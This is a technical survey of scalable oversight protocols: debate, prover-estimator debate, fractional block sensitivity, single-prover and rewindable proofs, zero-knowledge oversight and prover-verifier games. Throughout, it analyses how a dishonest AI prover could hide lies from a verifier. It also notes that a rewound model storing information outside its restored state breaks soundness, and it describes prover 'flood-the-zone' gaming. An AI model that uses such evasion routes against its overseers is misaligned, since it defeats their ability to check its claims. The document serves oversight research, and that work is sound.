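*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* restates the problem with two oracles. H stands for human judgement and D for what the debaters know, and both can answer yes, no or "unknown". D can answer every question H can, and some that H can't. The model assumes that any answer from D has a longer derivation in steps that H can judge.

Let Alice's reasoning take t = 100,000 steps, each of which may query D, and let the derivation of each answer take another 100,000 steps. A debate in two stages would go as follows:

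1. Alice writes out her reasoning, including D's answers.
2. Bob points to an answer that he says is wrong.
3. Alice writes out the human-checkable derivation of that one answer.
4. Bob points to a wrong step in the derivation, and the verifier checks it with at most one question to a person.

Alice writes 2t = 200,000 steps instead of t² = 10 billion. With k such levels, she writes about kt steps instead of tᵏ.

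The saving disappears if Alice writes yes or no where D's real answer is "unknown". Suppose she does this at every step and exactly one of her answers is wrong. Bob has access to the same D but can't use it to find the mistake. To be sure of finding it, he would have to make her expand all 100,000 answers, which again takes ten billion steps. If he picks one answer at random, he has a 1 in 100,000 chance of catching her.

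The same post explores a way for Bob to show that Alice can't answer such questions at all. In the example with primes, he chooses two primes, multiplies them and gives the product to a fresh copy of Alice. If she also claims that this number has no factors, he reveals them. For this to work in general, Bob must be able to invent questions that look just like the disputed ones and have an answer that only he knows. That is impossible in practice for some problems, such as finding an input that a cryptographic hash function maps to a required output, because designers build these functions so that nobody can find even one such input.

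### An opponent who only estimates

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced a protocol, developed with Piliouras, in which Bob never has to find the flaw. Bob estimates how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and Alice has to say where his estimates are wrong. The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, the condition the theorem places on arguments. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the corrected version.

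The debate has d levels, and at each level Alice splits a claim into q sub-claims. An agreed rule turns the answers to the sub-claims into an answer to the claim. The number ρ, which is at least 1, limits how sensitive this rule may be to mistakes.

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. The verifier draws a yes or no with that probability, and Alice earns 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ if it matches her answer.
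2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q sub-claims.
3. Bob states a probability for every combination of answers to the sub-claims.
4. The verifier draws one combination using Bob's probabilities and applies the rule, which gives 1 for yes or 0 for no. If Alice said "too low", she earns this result minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the reverse. At k levels above the bottom, the verifier divides the amount by ρᵏ.
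5. Alice picks a sub-claim, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 on it, starting from the probability that Bob has just given it.
6. At the bottom, a person judges the last claim, and the verifier scores Bob's probability against that judgement in the same way. A copy of Alice that has not seen the debate supplies the evidence, so she can't tailor it.

Bob loses whatever Alice earns, so the game is zero-sum.

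Suppose Alice claims that a composite number is prime and splits the possible factors into ten ranges, exactly one of which contains a factor. Each sub-claim states that one range contains no factor. Bob has run a primality test, so he gives the main claim probability 0. He estimates that exactly one sub-claim is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a 90% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, because the number cannot be prime if one range contains a factor.

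If Alice picks a range and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 if the range is empty and loses 0.9 if it isn't. If she knows no more than Bob, her expected gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Saying "too high" also gives an expected gain of 0. When neither side can find the flaw, Bob loses in the older protocol, but in this one Alice earns nothing.

### Why a true argument must be stable

Suppose instead that the number is prime. A dishonest Bob can give the same estimates, 0 for the main claim and 90% for each sub-claim. Alice knows that all ten ranges are empty, but whichever estimate she challenges is off by only ten percentage points. If they split the ranges into ten again, Bob can spread the error so that each estimate is off by only one point. The verifier therefore can't distinguish a dishonest Bob facing a prime from an honest Bob facing a composite number, because both can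 give the same estimates.

The designers chose to reject both arguments. To win with a true claim, Alice has to find an argument that is ρ-stable. This means that for every ε > 0, if each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most ε, then

P[the rule gives the wrong answer] ≤ ρ·ε.

The bound must hold even if errors tend to occur together, whereas the Lipschitz condition for stochastic oracles assumes independent answers. Under Bob's estimates, each sub-answer is wrong with probability 0.1 and the conclusion is certainly wrong, so the ten ranges are 10-stable at best.

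Stability limits how much Bob can shrink an error by spreading it across sub-claims. If ρ is 4 and his estimate for a claim is off by 40 points, consistent estimates must be off by at least 10 points on one of its sub-claims. The rewards grow fourfold at each level down to compensate, so Bob gains nothing by hiding an error deeper in the argument.

Completeness and soundness in the main theorem are statements about Alice's expected payoff instead of the probability that the verifier accepts:

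- **Completeness.** Suppose that, for at least a share 1 − γ of questions, Alice can correctly answer the question and every sub-claim, and that her argument is ρ-stable for at least the same share. Then she has a strategy that, for at least 1 − 2γ of questions, earns an expected payoff of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, however much computing power Bob has.
- **Soundness.** For every strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that holds her average payoff over all questions to at most P[her answer is right]/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. His strategy is a circuit whose size is of order q·2³ᵍ·n·d²/η², with g = q, and which can consult Alice's strategy at every gate. Here n is the length of the question, and η is a margin that the designer chooses.

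Soundness doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument can cost Alice a true claim but does not help her win with false ones.

With ρ = 4 and d = 3, an always-honest Alice earns at least 1/256 ≈ 0.0039. An Alice who is right on 90% of questions earns at most 0.0035 + η, so η has to be well below 0.0004 to tell the two apart. Bob's work grows with 1/η² and, much faster, with the number of sub-claims, q. The exponential factor is 512 for three sub-claims, about a billion for ten and about 10⁸⁹ for 99, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant. A vote over 99 research papers would have to be split into smaller steps before the theorem gave Bob a feasible strategy.

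### Averages, and who commits first

The soundness proof constructs Bob's estimates by repeated correction. The initial estimates give every combination of answers the same probability. As long as Alice has a test that can tell the estimates from the truth, on average over all questions, the proof adjusts them to defeat that test. After a limited number of adjustments, no such test remains. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because each adjustment requires the correct answers. The proof shows only that a strategy of the stated size exists, and training would have to find it.

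Because the tests average over questions, Bob may still be badly wrong about a particular question, and Alice may gain by lying about it. The result of one debate is therefore weak evidence about that question. The theorem supports using debate as a training signal, where an Alice who lies often will get less reward over many questions.

The order in which the players choose their strategies matters because the proof builds Bob's strategy around a fixed Alice, and a different Alice might have a test that the same Bob fails. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore use a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy first and a follower responds as well as possible. They prove that whenever Alice leads in such an equilibrium, or a close approximation of one, she answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, which is 95% for ε = 1%. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, this guarantee requires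 her to have solvable sub-claims and stable arguments on all but about one question in 25,600. They recommend training Bob several times for every update to Alice, so that he always stays close to his best response.

In a reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving, Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. The difficulty in 2020 was telling a certain kind of honest argument from obfuscated ones, and a protocol can always achieve soundness by rejecting both. That criticism seems right for arguments like the ten ranges. But the theorem offers something new for stable arguments, because Alice can win with a true claim and Bob can limit her average payoff from false ones without finding the flaw.

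### Choosing what to check by its weight

In 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol for the same class of arguments. Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend only on the structure of Alice's argument, and does not estimate anything.

Alice states an answer to every sub-claim. A sensitive block is a set of these answers that would change the conclusion if all of them were reversed. If her conclusion is false but follows from her answers, the answers she got wrong must form a sensitive block, because correcting them gives the true conclusion. Bob doesn't know which block it is, so he needs a good chance of picking an answer from it, whichever block it is.

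To get one, he gives each sub-claim i a weight tᵢ of at least 0, chosen so that the weights in every sensitive block add up to at least 1. He makes the total weight as small as possible. This minimum is the fractional block sensitivity of the rule at Alice's answers:

fbs = min Σ tᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ ≥ 1 over every sensitive block.

Bob then picks sub-claim i with probability tᵢ/fbs. Alice's false answers have a combined weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/fbs. A theorem about linear optimisation shows that fbs is also the smallest ρ for which the step is ρ-stable.

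In the earlier example, Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim when most do not, so at least 17 of the 66 answers are false. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17 ≈ 3.9. For a two-thirds majority of a very large number of papers, the total approaches 4, and one random check catches a lie with probability 1/4. If she instead says that 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, each of the 50 needs a weight of 1, and the total is 50.

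The sensitivity also depends on which answer Alice defends. If a conclusion requires all 99 sub-claims to be true and she says they are, the sensitivity is 99. If she says the conclusion fails because sub-claim 7 is false, the sensitivity is 1, since Bob only has to check sub-claim 7.

The idea comes from research on how many bits of an input an algorithm must read. *Rational degree is polynomially related to degree* (2026) traces a closely related measure, randomised certificate complexity, to a 2008 paper by Scott Aaronson. In *Composition limits and separating examples for some Boolean function complexity measures* (2013), Gilmer, Saks and Srinivasan described a verifier that checks each bit with probability equal to its weight. Applied to the 66 papers, this verifier would check about four on average and find at least one false answer 64% of the time.

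At each level of the new protocol, the debaters do the following:

1. Alice splits the current claim into q sub-claims and answers each one. She loses at once if her answers don't imply what she said about the claim.
2. Bob computes the fractional block sensitivity. If it is above the agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, he picks a sub-claim using the weights, and they continue with that one.

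After d levels, the verifier asks a person about the remaining claim, and Alice wins if her answer matches.

An honest Alice who can solve all the sub-claims and has an argument within the limit always wins, so completeness is 1. If her main answer is false, each level leads to another false answer with probability at least 1/ρ unless she has already lost. One run therefore catches her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With three levels and 99 sub-claims at each, the full argument has 99³ = 970,299 claims at the bottom:

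| What Alice says at each step | Sensitivity | Chance that one run catches a lie |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 99 sub-claims are true, and all are needed | 99 | at least 1 in 970,299 |
| 50 of 99 are true, and the majority decides | 50 | at least 1 in 125,000 |
| About two thirds are true, and the majority decides | 4 | at least 1 in 64 |

For a sensitivity of 4, the verifier's chance of accepting a false claim after one run can be as high as 63/64. The verifier can lower it by repeating the debate and rejecting if Alice ever loses. After 293 runs the chance is below 1%, and people have judged 293 claims instead of 970,299.

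These bounds hold for every question, so the guarantee is worst-case. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning that each does best by being honest whatever the other does. Bob's choice depends on Alice's stated answers but not on how she arrived at them, so neither player has to commit first. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Bob still has to compute the weights, and the number of sensitive blocks can grow exponentially with q. For a majority vote the weights follow from symmetry, but they could be harder to compute for other rules.

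The protocol treats human judgement as a fixed function, so it must change when readers disagree. If a quarter of readers reject an honest answer, Alice will almost certainly lose at least one of 293 runs. The verifier could instead ask several readers and use the majority answer. If at least 70% of readers agree on each bottom-level question, then by Hoeffding's bound, asking 129 readers per question keeps the chance that an honest Alice loses any run below 1%. This takes 37,797 human answers in total.

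### How few questions could be enough?

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it can only query human judgement as a black box. Suppose that every step of an argument has sensitivity at least ρ and that all the questions at the bottom are different. Then any method that gives the right verdict with probability at least 1 − ε needs at least

(1 − 2ε)·ρᵈ

questions. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and a 1% error, this is 63, compared with the 293 that the protocol uses. The bound applies to each particular argument, not just to the hardest ones, and it holds even if the checker can see the entire argument and has an honest Bob to help.

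The proof resembles the construction of oracles that defeat every verifier. It finds a group of human answers that would change the conclusion if reversed, but that the checker rarely asks about. In the example with 66 of 99 papers, if each paper's support depends on a similar vote, and so on for three levels, the main claim rests on 66³ = 287,496 supporting answers at the bottom. Reversing 17 at each level, or 17³ = 4,913 answers altogether, overturns it. That is 1.7% of the supporting answers, so a checker that asks only a few questions will probably miss all of them.

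The count includes Bob's questions as well as the verifier's. The 2023 protocol needs only one human answer when judgement is fixed, but it requires Bob to examine the whole written-out argument. If Bob already knew where the flaw was, one question would also be enough here. The bound therefore applies to obfuscated arguments, where Bob can learn about the bottom-level claims only by asking.

Li and colleagues see two possible ways around it. One is to use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice, which their protocol largely ignores. The other is to look inside the black box, as the proof of IP = PSPACE does, but they consider this implausible for human judgement.

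### Which real arguments are stable?

The best candidates are conclusions that rest on many pieces of evidence and have a clear margin. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention empirical science and legal arguments as examples. For software, they suggest that Alice could support her code with enough tests that the evidence remains convincing even if Bob doubts any one of them.

Mathematical proofs usually fail the condition because one wrong step can invalidate the result. The same is true of claims that every passage of a contract is right or that a program has no security flaws. Brown-Cohen and colleagues hope that debaters could prove the mathematical parts of an argument in Lean and use debate only for the parts that need human judgement. This would help with proofs, but a claim about a whole contract would still be sensitive to a single mistake if every clause needed a human reader.

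More evidence for each step does not solve this problem. In 2025 Brown-Cohen and Irving argued that stable versions exist whenever enough independent evidence supports the claims at the bottom, but they used the earlier definition of stability. The corrected definition allows errors to occur together. If a conclusion needs ten things to be true and separate evidence supports each, its sensitivity is at least ten, however much evidence there is. Bob can still suppose that the evidence for one of the ten is misleading, without saying which.

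An argument that looks robust at every step also becomes easier to overturn as levels are added. With a two-thirds majority at each of three levels, the conclusion survives a few random errors, but errors in a particular 1.7% of the answers can overturn it. A bias shared among readers could produce errors in those places, and the protocol would not detect them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how often real problems have stable arguments. The physics debates of 2020 are some of the only evidence, and they are discouraging because even the honest arguments depended on many sub-claims that all had to be right. Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no justification that is small or robust enough. Some plans for using debate already depend on how common stable arguments are. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), Buhl, Pfau and colleagues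 outlined how a developer might argue that an AI system is safe. Their outline requires a debate protocol without obfuscated arguments, and they chose prover-estimator debate, which needs the stability assumption to work.

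## One prover under restrictions on the computation, 2026

Every debate protocol so far is unsound without an honest opponent. In July 2026 Chen and colleagues asked whether a verifier could do without one. They point out that debate needs two equally able models with a real incentive to oppose each other, at least one of which must be truthful. A developer who doubts one model may have little reason to trust a second trained the same way.

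No single prover can help with every computation, because a verifier that skips most of an oracle's answers cannot check their parity. In a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Chen and colleagues therefore restrict either the computation or the oracle. Most of their protocols require the computation to be ε-robust, meaning its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. They consider this requirement natural for human judgement, since people make mistakes.

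### Ninety spot checks

Suppose a review procedure puts 10,000 questions to an oracle, and its output can change only if more than 5% of the answers are false. The prover says that the output is yes. The simplest protocol for this case uses fingerprints, as in Kilian's argument systems:

1. The prover runs the procedure, records every question and answer, and sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the record.
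2. Using Kilian's method, it proves that it knows a record that matches the fingerprint. It also proves that the procedure, given the recorded answers, asks exactly the recorded questions and outputs yes.
3. The verifier picks entries at random. The prover reveals them, with evidence that they match the fingerprint, and the verifier puts the same questions to the oracle. It rejects if any answer differs.

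The second step does not involve the oracle. Once the answers are on record, the rest is an ordinary computation, which the older methods can handle. A lying prover can pass this step only by recording false answers, and it needs more than 500 of them. Each random check finds one with probability above 5%, so the probability that 90 checks all miss is below

0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 0.0099.

The verifier therefore catches the lie with 99% probability, unless the prover breaks the cryptography. Even if the procedure involved ten million questions, 90 checks would be enough, because the number of checks depends only on ε. It rises to 459 for ε = 1% and 4,603 for ε = 0.1%.

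Chen and colleagues suggest that many tasks could be made robust by rephrasing questions, or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes, but not against a prover that chooses where to lie. Suppose a contract passes only if all 100 clauses are fair, and one is unfair. To make the contract pass, the prover has to falsify one of the 100 answers. If the procedure instead asks 101 readers about each clause, and they all agree, the prover has to falsify 51 of the 10,100 answers, or about 0.5%, and these can all be about the same clause. Finding a falsified answer with 99% probability takes 910 random checks, whereas asking about every clause once takes 100. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn redundancy into robustness in general.

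### Holding the prover to one record

Fingerprints give only computational soundness. To get statistical soundness, Chen and colleagues apply proofs of proximity to the true record of questions and answers. If the true output is no, robustness guarantees that more than a fraction ε of the entries in this record would have to change for it to lead to a yes.

The verifier does not hold the record, so it has to ask the prover for each entry. If all the questions depend only on the input, two checks are enough. The verifier confirms each revealed answer with the oracle, and the prover uses the layer-by-layer protocol of Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum to show that each revealed question is the one the procedure requires. Without the second check, the prover could replace an awkward question with an easy one and answer it truthfully.

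In most reviews, later questions depend on earlier answers. A few false answers in the first round lead to different questions in the second, and the prover has many sets of false answers to choose from. It could wait to see which second-round entries the verifier requests, then pick a set that makes those entries look right. To prevent this, the prover must start by sending a checksum of each round's record. Two different records never have the same checksum if both are close to the same third record.

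A checksum of two numbers is enough if the prover can change at most one entry. Suppose a round's answers are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The first number is their sum, 3. The second is the sum of each answer times its position, 1 + 3 + 4 = 8. Changing the second answer to 1 turns the checksum into 4 and 10, and changing the fifth turns it into 4 and 13. The prover therefore can't send one checksum and choose between these two records later. Allowing for r changed entries takes 2r numbers. The parties then run one proof of proximity per round of questions, from the last round to the first, and each proof also covers the checksums.

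An answer in a later round counts as false only if it is wrong for the question asked, even if an earlier lie led to that question. This makes robustness a strict condition. For example, if one early answer decides which of two databases a review searches, a single lie there can change everything that follows, even if every later answer is true. Such a procedure is not robust, however many questions it asks.

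### What the verifier spends

In the formulas below, ℓ is the number of oracle questions, d is the number of rounds they come in, D is the depth of the circuit and n is the input length. The chance of accepting a false claim is 2^(−σ) in the first two rows. The formulas leave out constants, logarithmic factors and the length of each question.

| Protocol of Chen and colleagues | Soundness | Oracle queries | Verifier's time | Rounds of messages |
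| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust, one round of questions | statistical | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D |
| Robust, d rounds of questions | statistical | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Robust, with fingerprints | computational | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | constant |
| Low-degree oracle | computational | 1 | n | log n |

The first two protocols reduce oracle queries but not necessarily computer time. With a million questions and ε = 5%, the term εℓ is 50,000, and the formula multiplies it by the depth. That may be acceptable when each query takes an expert an hour.

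All four protocols need a written description of the procedure before they start. Chen and colleagues say that tasks nobody knows how to specify are an open problem. Recursive debate requires a less complete description in advance, because Alice chooses how to break the question down as she goes.

### An oracle that answers at every point

The last row of the table replaces robustness with the assumption that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, which anyone can query at points that do not correspond to ordinary questions. For example, the oracle could square its input modulo 101, and the procedure could query it at 3 and then 5.

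The prover encodes the questions as G(z) = 2z + 1, whose values at 1 and 2 are 3 and 5. It encodes the answers as F(z) = (2z + 1)² = 4z² + 4z + 1, whose values at those points are 9 and 25. It commits to both polynomials with a fingerprint that lets it later prove their values at any point. It also proves that the procedure outputs yes with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks a random u and uses a single query to check that F(u) is the oracle's answer to G(u).

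Suppose the prover needs the second answer to be 26. It could use 4z² + 5z, which equals 9 at 1 and 26 at 2. At u = 10 this polynomial gives 450, which is 46 modulo 101. The oracle's answer to G(10) = 21 is 441, which is 37 modulo 101, so the verifier rejects. The false polynomial agrees with the true one only at z = 1, so the verifier detects it on 100 of the 101 possible challenges.

A human reader can't answer such a query. Chen and colleagues have databases in mind, since any table of data has a low-degree extension, though someone the verifier trusts would still have to compute that extension. They also hope to cover oracles that a simple machine learning model could learn.

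### Restoring an earlier state of the model

A developer who runs an AI model can save its state and restore it later. Guan, Kalai and colleagues used this ability to build a proof system they call a rewindable interactive proof (*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, October 2026).

The prover computes a long record of the computation and keeps it in memory. The verifier then saves the model's state, asks for one entry, restores the saved state and asks for another. Each answer depends only on the saved state and the current question, so the answers form a fixed table, as if the model had written the record down in advance, and the verifier needs no fingerprint. Random questions are enough if the computation is robust, whereas cross-examination, which uses copies of a debater in the same way, relies on an honest opponent to choose the questions.

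Two separated provers can also force answers into a fixed table, but less efficiently, because repeating one random question to the second prover often misses an inconsistency. Take a rewindable proof that asks 1,000 questions and accepts a false claim with probability at most 1/3. Guan and colleagues show how to convert it into a two-prover proof, but the guaranteed bound on the error becomes

1 − (2/3)/1,000 ≈ 0.9993.

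Getting this below 1% takes 6,906 repetitions, compared with five for the rewindable version.

Their protocol for robust computations first stores the record in an error-correcting code, which makes any two valid records differ in many places. The verifier checks a few places to confirm that the record is close to a valid one that leads to the claimed output. It then recovers some randomly chosen questions and answers from the record, with the prover's help, and asks the oracle the same questions. If the verifier makes (ln 6)/ε of these spot checks, or 36 when ε is 5%, the probability that they all miss is at most 1/6. The other two parts of the proof can each fail with probability 1/12, for a total failure probability of at most 1/3.

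The honest prover's work is proportional to the size of the computation. The verifier must read the whole circuit once, in a preparation step that can be reused for any number of inputs. After that, its running time is roughly the length of the input and output plus 1/ε, without the εℓD term in the earlier table.

The protocol uses no cryptography, so it holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power. Guan and colleagues see this as an advantage now that AI is bringing cryptographic assumptions under closer scrutiny. They cite AI-discovered results from October 2026, still under review, that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long it takes to solve logical formulas. If correct, the results would also lead to a faster attack on the problem on which elliptic-curve encryption relies.

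Soundness covers only provers that the verifier can rewind completely. If the model can store information in a file or on a website that the verifier does not restore, it can find out after a rewind what the verifier has already asked, and the guarantee fails. The saved state must also include the model's source of random numbers. A developer can arrange complete rewinding on its own machines. Someone using the model over the internet has to trust whoever runs it, or rely on trusted hardware to do the restoring.

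### Seventy-six queries in place of 67 million

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on the handwritten digits from the 2018 debate experiment. Their oracle was a copy of that experiment's judge, a classifier that guesses a digit from six visible pixels. The computation ran the classifier on many random six-pixel views of one image and output whether a majority of the guesses matched a given digit. They varied the number of views from 2⁸ (256) to 2²⁶ (about 67 million).

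The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries at every size, with a chance of error below one in a trillion. The number hardly changed because about 31% of the answers would have had to be false to change the result, whatever the number of views. The chance that 77 spot checks would all miss those false answers is 0.69⁷⁷, which is below 2⁻⁴¹. At the largest size, the verifier took 1.9 milliseconds, compared with about 16 for running the computation directly. The prover took about 60 times as long as the direct computation.

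This test shows that the protocol runs but not that it is needed, because, as Guan and colleagues point out, the verifier could have estimated such a majority without a prover by sampling about as many views. They also kept only images whose result was fairly robust at the smallest size. A harder test would use a procedure in which later questions depend on earlier answers.

In a second experiment, which used no oracle, Guan and colleagues took Flock, a state-of-the-art system that proves batches of hash computations, and replaced its cryptographic fingerprints with rewinding. Their prover ran 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, partly because it used a lower security setting. Flock uses 128 bits of security because a prover that works offline can retry until a false proof happens to pass. A rewound prover gets only one attempt, which the verifier observes, so 40 bits are enough.

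### Private evidence and signed answers

Sometimes the prover's evidence is confidential. An employer may need to check an AI's assessment that someone is fit to work at heights, but have no right to see the medical records behind it. A zero-knowledge proof would show that the assessment is correct and reveal nothing else. Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026), in *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, proved that no protocol can provide such proofs for every computation with an oracle, even if the verifier may run for longer than the computation itself.

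The hard case resembles drug testing. The secret is a 100-bit string that describes a molecule, the oracle gives the results of 100 laboratory tests on any molecule, and the prover claims to know a molecule that passes them all. If every test result is an independent coin flip, each of the 2¹⁰⁰ molecules passes all the tests with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so with probability about 37% none does. In that case a dishonest prover can pick any molecule and run the honest prover's program on it, with a pass as the input for every test result. The verifier receives exactly the messages it would have received if the molecule had passed. It can discover the lie only by testing that molecule itself, which requires knowing its structure. Any sound protocol therefore reveals the whole secret, at least for this computation.

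Debate does not avoid the problem. If both debaters know the secret, the dishonest one can reveal it. If only Alice knows it, Bob and the verifier act as a single verifier, so the same argument applies. Robustness does not solve the problem either, since a single spot check of whether a given molecule binds to its target reveals the molecule's structure. The theorem does not rule out private proofs for particular tasks, because real test results follow patterns and many computations do not put the whole secret into a question.

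Chiesa and colleagues get around the limit by having the oracle sign its answers. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that anyone can check. The protocol works as follows:

1. The prover runs the computation and collects a signature on every question and answer.
2. It proves, with a zero-knowledge argument, that it holds a record that leads to the claimed output and in which every signature is valid.
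3. The verifier checks this argument and asks the oracle nothing.

This works for every computation, including parity, because a prover that cannot forge signatures cannot record a false answer. The construction assumes that certain hash functions are secure and that the signer is honest and keeps the key safe, but it does not require robustness or an honest opponent. The signer sees every question, so the physician in the example still reads the medical records.

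This protocol saves no human effort when the oracle is a person. In the other protocols, the prover predicts what people would say, and people answer only the questions the verifier checks. Nobody can predict a signature, so a review with 10,000 judgements needs 10,000 signed answers. Signing is therefore better suited to databases and laboratory equipment, or to cases where many verifiers need to check the same result.

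### Three measures of stability

Each main approach to oversight with an oracle limits how easily wrong answers can change the result. The 2023 debate protocol uses the Lipschitz constant K, the debate protocols for obfuscated arguments use fractional block sensitivity, and the single-prover protocols use robustness. The table compares them on procedures with about 10,000 questions.

| Procedure | K | Fractional block sensitivity | Share of answers that must be false |
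| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority, 70% say yes | 4.7 | 3.5 | 20% |
| Majority, almost evenly split | 80 | 5,001 | 0.01% |
| All clauses must pass, and all do | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| All clauses must pass, and one clearly fails | 1 | 1 | 0.01% |
| All clauses must pass, with 691 readers for each and 70% approval | at most about 10 | 34,800 | 0.002% |

Robustness is stricter than a bound on fractional block sensitivity. Li and colleagues show that an ε-robust computation has a sensitivity of at most about 1/ε, because equal weights on all answers satisfy their condition. But a computation with low sensitivity need not be robust, as the fourth row shows. Bob needs to check only the clause that fails, but the robustness condition applies equally to every answer, so one decisive answer among 10,000 is enough to rule the procedure out.

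K differs from the other two in the last row. To make a bad clause pass, the prover has to shift that clause's approval rate a long way, and K is small because only large shifts matter. But the false answers can all concern one clause in 10,000, which random checks will rarely hit. The 2023 protocol still works in this case because an honest Bob knows which clause to challenge. Without Bob, the result requires many false answers, spread widely enough for random checks to find them.

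Even when all three conditions hold, doing without an opponent takes more work. In the earlier example of two-thirds majorities at three levels, overturning the conclusion takes 4,913 false answers out of 970,299. Uniform spot checks need 908 questions to find a false answer with 99% probability, while the debate protocol of Li and colleagues needs 293. The single prover must also write out all 970,299 answers, whereas Alice expands only the parts that Bob picks.

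### When readers disagree

These single-prover protocols assume that the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, as Guan and colleagues state in their definition. With a stochastic oracle, the verifier would reject almost every honest prover. If 75% of readers would say yes to each question and the prover records yes every time, a fresh reader would contradict the recorded answer a quarter of the time. The prover would pass 90 spot checks with probability 0.75⁹⁰, about one in 175 billion.

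As in the debate protocol of Li and colleagues, the verifier can ask several readers at each check and use the majority answer. If at least 75% of readers agree on every question, then by Hoeffding's bound, 73 readers per check keep the chance of rejecting an honest prover below 1%. The verifier then needs 90 × 73 = 6,570 human answers, which still does not grow with the length of the computation. If a question is so close that only 51% agree, each check needs 45,525 readers, and an honest prover may not be able to predict the majority.

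Using the majority answer also changes the claim. Suppose a study qualifies only if it meets ten criteria, and for each criterion, 90% of readers would say the study meets it. The study qualifies if the majority opinion decides each criterion. If a separate randomly chosen reader judges each criterion, it qualifies with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so a claim that it qualifies with probability at least 2/3 is false.

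To verify claims of that kind, the prover could record probabilities, as Alice does in the debate protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. It could then misstate a few of them by a lot or all of them by a little. Spot checks deal with a few large misstatements if the procedure is robust. Dealing with many small ones also requires a small Lipschitz constant and large samples at every check. With the tolerance that suited a clear majority in the 2023 protocol, one check took about 43,000 answers, so 90 checks would take about 3.9 million. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Guan and colleagues analyse such a combination.

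Signed answers have a different weakness when readers disagree. If a quarter of readers would say yes, a prover can repeat the question until it gets a yes, which takes four attempts on average, and record only that answer. The verifier accepts the answer because its signature is genuine. The signer can prevent this by keeping a log and signing only the first answer to each question.

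## Models trained to convince an exact checker, 2021 to 2026

Completeness guarantees only that a suitable honest prover exists, so an AI model has to be trained to play that part. The verifier may also need training if nobody has written one. In *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained both as neural networks. The verifier answers a yes-or-no question and is rewarded for being right. The prover, which is more capable, sends the verifier one message and is rewarded if the verifier answers yes, whatever the right answer is. The two therefore cooperate when the right answer is yes and compete when it is no. Ideally, the verifier learns to trust only messages that the prover could not have sent if the right answer were no.

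### Who chooses first

Whether an equilibrium of this game is a valid proof system depends on the order in which the players commit to their strategies. A small example adapted from Anil and colleagues shows why. A hidden bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the verifier has to say whether it is 1. The prover sees the bit, and its strategy is either to always send the bit truthfully or to always send a blank. The verifier sees only the message and states a probability, between 1% and 99%, that the bit is 1. The prover's penalty is −log₂ of that probability, which is 1 when the verifier says 50% and 6.64 when it says 1%.

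| Prover's average penalty | Sends the bit | Sends blanks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prover commits first, and the verifier adapts | 3.33 | 1 |
| Verifier commits first to believing only a 1 | 3.33 | 6.64 |

If the prover commits first, it sends blanks, so the verifier has no information and outputs 50% every time. Anil and colleagues call this failure "flood-the-zone". The average probability of a yes is one half whether the prover sends blanks or the bit, so blanks score better only because a confident no carries a steep penalty. If the verifier commits first, the prover does better by sending the bit, and the verifier is almost always right.

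If the prover and verifier choose their strategies at the same time, the good outcome is an equilibrium. Another equilibrium is for the prover to send blanks and the verifier to ignore every message, because neither player can then do better by changing strategy alone.

Anil and colleagues proved a general version for games in which some available verifier is complete and sound. If the verifier commits first and sees the question only afterwards, the equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols. This order matches the definition of soundness, in which one public procedure has to withstand every prover. If the verifier knew the question before committing, it could simply adopt the rule "always say yes" or "always say no", whichever was right for that question.

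In one experiment, the networks received 10 × 10 images of red and blue pixels, and each image contained a small plus sign. The prover saw the whole image and argued that the plus was blue. The verifier could examine only part of the image and relied on the prover's message to choose which part. The prover learned to send the location of the blue plus or, if there was none, of the most convincing patch it could find.

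Anil and colleagues then froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by searching directly for persuasive messages. On a scale where 1 means no false acceptances, the verifier scored 1.0 against the first attack and 0.99 against the second. A verifier trained with a fully cooperative prover scored 0 against both. These figures come from the best of four training runs. They acknowledge that their search may have missed some false proofs, so the test gives evidence of soundness but no bound on it.

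### A model that proves its own answers

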